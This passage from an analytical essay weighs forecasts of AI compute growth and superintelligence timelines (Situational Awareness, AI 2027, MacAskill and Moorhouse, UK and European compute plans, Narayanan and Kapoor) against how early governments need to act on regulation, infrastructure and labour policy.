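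One person chose these grades, and some readers disputed the one marked wrong. That grade matters most because the case for locking down the AI companies depends on secrecy giving the US a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few months might decide a war if AI were improving fast enough. In that case secrecy would give the US a little extra time at a critical moment, a much narrower benefit than a lasting lead.

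Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sorted Aschenbrenner's predictions by subject and checked them against evidence up to May 2026. The predictions about technology and infrastructure had mostly come true or were on course. A few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, for example, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would improve by thinking for longer. He also predicted that electricity would become a bottleneck. The political predictions had mostly failed so far. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the US had loosened its controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

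Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so this verdict could still change. But Aschenbrenner's record on data centres is weak evidence about what Congress will do. Investment and chip production change slowly because companies order years ahead, whereas policy can reverse within weeks of an election or a new president taking office.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 presents a similar forecast as a timeline of events at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its hardware assumptions come from Dean's compute forecast, in which the leading company's computing power grows 20- to 40-fold by the end of 2027. OpenBrain uses this computing power to build AI that is especially good at AI research. AI fully automates coding and then, during 2027, advances to superintelligence. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. Few governments could design and pass a major law in that time,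 let alone build an agency to enforce it, so anyone who finds the scenario plausible has a reason to start that work at once.

Ten months later, AI Futures Project compared actual progress in 2025 with its own scenario's predictions (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Averaged by category, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace.

| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
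| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in compute | – | mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | – | behind |

Measured from the best model's starting score of 72%, the gain on the coding benchmark was only about a fifth of what was predicted. METR's time horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained a mistake.

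Weighting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, because 7 of the 15 concern compute. AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because most of its uncertainty about dates comes from how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system, which matters for any argument that starts from chips. In 2025, capabilities advanced more slowly than expected even though compute grew roughly on schedule.

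In the scenario, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which moves the period in its model to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Two of the authors had still later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

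The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to fail, and for revising them. But one year of data is weak evidence for a new date. Applying a 65% multiplier also means assuming that every later step will be late by the same proportion. The last steps depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the 2025 data provides little evidence about that.

### A century of progress in a decade

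MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their case for early action on what happens after AI matches human researchers. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and perhaps much sooner, but their case doesn't depend on it happening by 2027.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. In early 2025, effective training compute was growing about 10× a year and the hardware available for inference about 2.5×. If developers used all of this growth to run more AI researchers, AI's research effort would grow 25× a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human research effort grows about 4%. They therefore describe AI's effort as growing 600 times as fast.

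That ratio matters only once AI's research effort is no longer negligible. Suppose AI now does 0.1% as much research as people do. If its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would reach 2.5% of the human total after one year, about 60% after two and about 15 times the human total after three. For most of that period, the output of laboratories would look almost normal. The 0.1% is made up, though, and a system that cannot do research contributes nothing however many copies run.

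To turn research effort into progress, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth of technology = *a* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. The first exponent is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and the second is negative because ideas get harder to find. For technology to advance ten times as fast, *S* first has to rise 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)), then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, the world has made a century's progress and *S* is about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰).

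In one scenario presented as conservative, training compute stops growing once AI matches human researchers. Algorithms then improve 2.5× a year and the computing power available for inference doubles every year, so research effort grows 5× a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. The hardware assumption is not very conservative, because a decade of doubling is a thousandfold increase in computing power. Even if chips become 1.4× as efficient each year, that increase needs about 35 times the electricity. Starting from 30 gigawatts, demand would rise to more than 1,000 gigawatts, or 30% of the electricity the world used in 2025.

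Their conclusion survives this objection because it needs only a 620-fold increase, and better algorithms alone would provide a 9,500-fold increase (2.5¹⁰). Two other objections are stronger. If better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithmic progress would slow down along with the hardware. Drug trials and other physical experiments also take time, however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this second point but think the surplus of research effort is large enough to make up for the delay.

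Their worry is that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They want institutions to start on six things early:

- prevent an extreme concentration of power, for instance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries;
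- make it more likely that the politicians and executives in charge of advanced AI are competent and accountable;
- build AI tools that help people forecast, negotiate and make decisions;
- remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI;
- begin designing laws for new areas, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space;
- help more people understand what may be coming.

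*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that preparation can't all wait until superintelligent AI can help, because some of the dangers would come first. It also argues that countries are more likely to agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it. The version in Forethought's newsletter adds a call for better technical knowledge within government.

Most of these requests would do little harm if the forecast is wrong. A government that removes pointless rules or trains its officials benefits even if AI stalls. The first request conflicts with Aschenbrenner's national project. He wants to bring the best researchers and the largest data centres together under one government, while MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread that power widely. Both proposals start from nearly the same growth rates, so the rates are no basis for choosing between them.

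### The UK's 5-gigawatt gap

A government can argue for building more computing power without believing in superintelligence. In the evidence annex to the UK Compute Roadmap, Britain's technology ministry warns of a "compute gap" of up to 5 gigawatts by 2030 (DSIT, 2025). McKinsey, which modelled supply and demand for the ministry, expects the capacity of Britain's data centres to grow from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 3.3 in 2030, while demand reaches between 5.1 and 8.5.

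The 5-gigawatt gap assumes the highest demand. McKinsey considers the middle case, with a gap of 3 gigawatts, more likely. The annex also gives a more favourable supply forecast, in which new data centres wait less time for a grid connection and capacity reaches 5.3 gigawatts in 2030.

| Demand in 2030 | Gap if supply is 3.3 GW | Gap if supply is 5.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | none |
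| Medium: 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High: 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

Faster grid connections would therefore close two-thirds of the gap in the middle case without requiring the government to buy any chips.

A more basic problem is that the gap doesn't measure how much computing the UK needs to host. McKinsey estimated how much companies and consumers will use AI and converted this into gigawatts, but much of that computing could happen abroad. DSIT itself notes that training rarely needs a nearby data centre, and that present capacity covers the work that has to stay in the UK. The public sector, which has some of the strongest reasons to keep data at home, would need at most 0.2 gigawatts in 2030. Electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in America in 2023, so a company may rent chips overseas just because it's cheaper. The country would then import computing as it imports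 many other things, with some risk that a foreign government or supplier cuts it off.

The annex has better evidence of unmet need on a much smaller scale. Researchers in London who built an AI model to diagnose eye diseases had to shrink their scans from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, partly because they had too little computing power. They used 8 to 16 chips for a month, drawing at most about 6 kilowatts. Five gigawatts is roughly 800,000 times as much, so a government could meet many needs like theirs with far less.

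DSIT also compares Britain with the government's ambitions and with rival countries. The government wants at least 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030, nearly twice the total that McKinsey expects. The ministry warns that Britain's share of the world's data-centre capacity could fall from 3% to 1.5%, and cites large programmes in France and India. But Britain's capacity would still almost double, and its share would halve only because the rest of the world was building faster. That is a problem if countries are competing over computing power, but much less of one if British firms can buy it as an input.

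The annex lists Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* among the sources for McKinsey's model, so the forecast is also not independent evidence for the urgency he describes. Someone who cites both the essay and the British figures is partly counting the same forecast twice.

### Europe's share

Europe 2031 is more open about competing with other regions. It says Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6% to 7% in early 2025. On present plans, that share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just over 5% in 2031. Europe 2031 calls for a share of 15% by 2031, and eventually one that roughly matches Europe's share of world GDP, currently about 25%. Of the 373 gigawatts projected worldwide for 2031, 15% is 56 gigawatts, compared with the 21 that Europe is on course to have.

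GDP is a poor standard for how many data centres a region should have. The Nordic countries host most of Europe's AI compute today, far more than their share of its GDP, and nobody says they should host less. Companies build data centres where power is cheap and permits are quick, and a region can use AI heavily without hosting it.

The better argument is that hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI compute would give Europe leverage, making foreign companies and governments hesitate to cut off its access to AI. Losing access is a reasonable concern for anything an economy depends on, but it doesn't establish how large Europe's share should be. Nobody knows whether 15% would deter an American president much more than 8% would. Leverage also depends on ownership. The French government could threaten an American company's data centre in France, but that data centre may run American models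 on American chips, which Washington could restrict. Europe also has leverage already, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's EUV machines. Europe 2031 itself expects Europe to use its place in the supply chain to get more chips.

Not every region can close this kind of gap. In Europe 2031's forecast, Europe's larger share reduces the US share by about 9 percentage points and China's by 1.5. If every region that felt behind tried to triple its share, chips would become more expensive and most of those regions would fail. The limited supply of chips still puts pressure on any single government to order early.

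### Computing power and GDP

Supporters of national computing programmes, notably in China, also point to a statistical link between GDP and an index of computing power. Countries with more computing power do tend to be richer, but this does not show that building data centres made them rich. Rich countries can afford more computers, and good universities, reliable electricity and large companies would raise both GDP and computing power.

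Part of the link can even come from how GDP is calculated. GDP includes investment, so a country that spends 1% of its GDP on constructing data centres adds to its GDP that year even if the buildings stand empty. Statisticians subtract imports, including chips, so the effect is smaller for a country that buys its hardware from abroad.

Better evidence would come from places that got data centres for reasons unrelated to their growth prospects, such as having a disused power station with a spare grid connection. Researchers could compare productivity there with productivity in similar places without one. A clear gain would support building data centres locally only if nearby firms benefited more than firms renting the same chips from a distance, and for most office software a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference.

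## Whether fast growth is a reason to act now

The usual argument for governments to act before anything has gone wrong is that laws and institutions take years to build, while computing power multiplies every year. Suppose a reform takes five years from first draft to full effect. If the amount of AI computing power added each year grows 2.5× annually, it will be about 100 times as large by the end of that period (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Companies are on course to add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so when a reform drafted that year took full effect in 2031, they would be adding about 3.1 billion a year.

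Growth probably won't stay that fast for so long. Even if a gigawatt supports 2.2 million H100-equivalents by then, 3.1 billion of them would need about 1,400 gigawatts, or two-fifths of the electricity the world uses now. The table shows growth in yearly additions at this rate and on two slower paths. In the middle column, growth falls to 1.7× a year after 2027, when Dean expected wafers to run short.

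| Time the reform takes | 2.5× every year | 2.5× in the first year, then 1.7× | Flat spending, chips improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| 3 years | 16× | 7× | 2.2× |
| 5 years | 98× | 21× | 3.7× |

How much fast growth matters depends on the law. If the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, a law that covers only runs at least as large as today's record will apply in five years to runs 3,000 times smaller than the new record. A law on unemployment benefits has no such threshold. The effects of AI also don't grow in proportion to the number of chips. A hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many AI workers, but a hundred times as much training compute only halves a language model's avoidable error.

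For a government, the more useful number is the growth rate of the harm it wants to prevent. If the harm grows by a factor of *g* a year and the reform takes *n* years, work has to begin when

current harm = acceptable harm / *g*ⁿ

Suppose a government wants better unemployment insurance in place before AI has eliminated 5% of jobs. If losses double every year and the reform takes five years, work has to begin when losses are at 0.16% (5 / 2⁵). Nobody could tell a loss that small from normal changes in employment, so a government that waited for proof would be late. If losses grow by a quarter each year, it can wait until they reach 1.6%. The employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs widened from 15% to 19% in the year to mid-2026, which is growth of about a quarter. One year of one measure is weak evidence, and growth could speed up. But using the growth rate of chips in this calculation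 assumes that job losses will grow just as fast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, applies similar reasoning to safety nets. Retraining programmes, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and funding for higher unemployment insurance all take years of legislative and administrative work, so the help will come too late if governments start only after mass job losses.

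The paper also discusses a common argument for preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe, whereas preparing twenty years too early wastes little, because skilled officials and testing centres are useful anyway. The paper only partly accepts this argument. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can prevent research whose benefits will then never be known. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always some small chance of catastrophe.

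### Growth that cannot last

A more specific argument for acting quickly is that AI's present growth cannot continue past about 2030, so a breakthrough is more likely before then. Aschenbrenner makes this argument alongside his forecast for 2027. He expects three sources of growth to run out. Companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets once a training run costs around a trillion dollars. Some hardware gains, such as the switch to shorter numbers, happen only once. And by 2030 much of the world's best technical talent will already be working on AI and will have found many of the easy improvements to algorithms.

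In the earlier example, AGI was equally likely to need any number of additional orders of magnitude of computing power from 0 to 12, and growth slowed from one order of magnitude a year to a quarter of one. If the example starts at the end of 2026 and growth slows at the end of 2030, computing power grows by 4 of the 12 orders of magnitude in the first four years, so the chance of AGI in that period is 33%. In the next four years it grows by only one more, so the chance is 8%. But the slow period lasts much longer, so AGI is still twice as likely to arrive after 2030 as before, and the median date is the end of 2038.

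If this is right, preparations that are ready by 2028 are worth much more than those ready in 2032. That favours measures that take a year or two, such as hiring technical staff or making companies report dangerous capabilities. A five-year reform that starts now would not be finished until after the most dangerous period.

The argument assumes that breakthroughs depend on effective compute. If AI still lacks some essential idea, the chance of finding it may depend instead on how many researchers look for it and for how long, and that chance would not drop sharply after 2030. The 2030 end date for fast growth is also a guess. Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep growing 11.5× a year, but it still grew 5× a year.

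### The view that people set the pace

Other writers think the speed at which AI changes society depends much more on organisations and people than on chips. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them. They see limits on the speed of all three stages, and growth in computing power mainly speeds up the first.

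In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a new capability, from diffusion, in which people change how they work. A company can deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. But nearly a year after ChatGPT got reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Institutions can change even more slowly: air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the cost of not modernising it is enormous.

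The ChatGPT example is weakened by a product update that largely solved the problem. GPT-5 turns reasoning on or off automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. Spending on AI has also grown faster than these examples suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with nearly twice the revenue forecasters had expected. But a company can pay for AI without reorganising its work around it, and the employment data so far fits slow diffusion better than fast.

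AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. In a large survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median dates were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Part of the 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions. The 2116 date is also hardly a firm estimate, since it had been 2164 a year earlier.

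Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should try to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to cope with harm that nobody predicted. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, their position is not an argument against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

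Their more recent position gives governments more to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. But they still expect the pace of AI's effects to be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Many people who point this out stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster.

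In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping AI under control requires no drastic policy interventions. In November 2026 they and Bommasani wrote that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, since controlling AI and adapting to it are different tasks. But the second is a reason to start soon, because if institutions are the slowest part of the process, reforming them has the longest lead time.

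### Replies from those who expect faster change

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the opposing view into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can agree about where AI is heading and reject the dates. Williams thinks dismissing the view would be wrong, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously.

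*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions from a slow start. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, just as Drum's lake looks empty for decades, but that doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

The disagreement is sharpest over self-improvement. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his defense of the framework holds only "unless and until" there is a break of this kind, but adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

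Some early evidence supports him. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that AI agents wrote based on open-ended research. They see a growing gap between such work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has progressed rapidly. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is necessary because a result like this can go out of date in months.

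Slow adoption offers little reassurance about dangers that don't depend on it. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for banks or hospitals to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They are partly right, since a criminal would still need access to the model and a laboratory, but thieves can copy a model that its developer never released. Slow adoption therefore means job losses will probably be gradual, but it is a poor reason to delay security measures.

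### Projections that help to fulfil themselves

If a projection persuades companies to invest, it helps cause the growth it predicts. People often say this of Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace with the law would fall behind. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmap.

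Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found that the law could hardly have been self-fulfilling in its first decade. Moore recalled of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". The law also survived partly because its meaning kept changing. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, then became a rule about memory chips, and later covered processor speed too.

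Moore's famous graph was also selective, leaving out chips from 1965 to 1968 because none came close to the complexity that was technically possible. In 1977 his Intel co-founder, Robert Noyce, published the same graph without that explanation, so readers saw what looked like unbroken growth. Moore's law held steady only from the late 1970s, with the density of memory chips doubling about every 26 months. By then manufacturers had settled on standard products, foreign competition had intensified, and companies were planning production around the trend.

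Forecasts of AI computing power can drive the investment that appears to confirm them. A company that expects its rivals to triple their computing power orders more chips, chipmakers expand, and the next count seems to match the forecast. This growth is not independent evidence that customers need the chips. The measures of AI computing power have also changed, from speed at 32-bit precision to speed at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, and now to the number of agents that chips can run, which has grown faster than 8-bit computing power. There was a good reason for each change, but a series of changes can hide a slowdown.

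Chipmakers could make Moore's law come true because they controlled how many transistors they put on a chip. AI companies control how many chips they order, as long as investors keep funding them, but they cannot decide how quickly a hospital reorganises its work to use AI. If governments respond to a forecast of mass unemployment with laws that slow automation, the forecast could turn out to be wrong.

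### Who gains from the belief

Many of the people who publish these projections benefit when others believe them. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AGI, Altman's company needs investors, and consulting firms sell advice about AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

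Measurements can have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Epoch AI also produces most public figures on AI computing power. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

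A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, and claims about hardware are fairly easy to check. For example, Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips was within about 7% of Nvidia's own shipment figures. Nobody can check this way whether AI will do most jobs by 2035, so the interests of anyone who predicts it deserve more weight. Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book and have helped found a research organisation based on similar ideas. An interest can also make a forecast more credible. Companies that spend their own money on chips have more reason to forecast demand accurately than the companies that sell them, because the buyers lose money if they are wrong and the sellers have already been paid.

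### Which policies depend on the forecast

Governments will have to make some decisions before anyone can settle these disputes, but they can still ask how much each policy depends on the forecast, as Sarma and colleagues do.

Some AI policies are useful however fast computing power grows. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) suggest nine directions for policy, including building AI expertise in government. Officials who understand AI can judge both current and future products, so the money is well spent even if growth stops. Acemoglu wants governments to act even though he expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over a decade.

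The paper's main aim is AI that makes human skills more valuable. It describes three imagined tools for aircraft maintenance, two of which illustrate this aim. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics. The other advises a trained mechanic on tests and procedures, which makes the training more valuable. To encourage tools of the second kind, the paper considers tax reform, antitrust enforcement and investment in health care and education. These policies could help whether AI improves slowly or quickly, but they would stop working if robots learned to do the whole repair.

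Other policies are worthwhile only if growth continues. One is Europe 2031's proposal that Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. Buying chips too early is wasteful, because they last only a few years and the computing power a dollar buys grows 30% to 49% a year. A buyer who is two years early gets only 45% to 59% as much computing power for the same money. Power lines and grid connections last for decades, and factories or homes can use them if data centres don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady investment in infrastructure, research and training whatever the timeline, which is good advice for the grid but not for chips.

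A government can also tie a policy to a measured threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines once AI can complete multi-week software projects by itself, or once it automates more than half of AI research. They would base security policy on what AI can do, and help for workers mainly on observed effects such as job losses. Altman's tax would work similarly, since it would rise with GDP.

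This approach reduces the harm from false alarms, but the threshold has to leave enough time to act. The length of the software tasks that AI can do doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow tenfold, from one working day to two working weeks, in about two years. A government that needs two years to prepare for AI that can do two-week tasks should therefore start when AI can do one-day tasks. It could also pass laws in advance, such as one that extends unemployment benefits only when unemployment reaches a set level.

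Somebody also has to measure whether AI has crossed the threshold. Training compute is relatively easy to measure, and a developer can report it before releasing a model, but smaller models soon match the abilities of larger ones. Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released.

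The share of AI research done by AI would probably give the best warning of a sudden acceleration, but AI companies have most of the data. They may be reluctant to disclose it, since a high figure could help competitors or lead to regulation. A government that wants to act when the share reaches a certain threshold will need the legal power to inspect the companies' records well before then.
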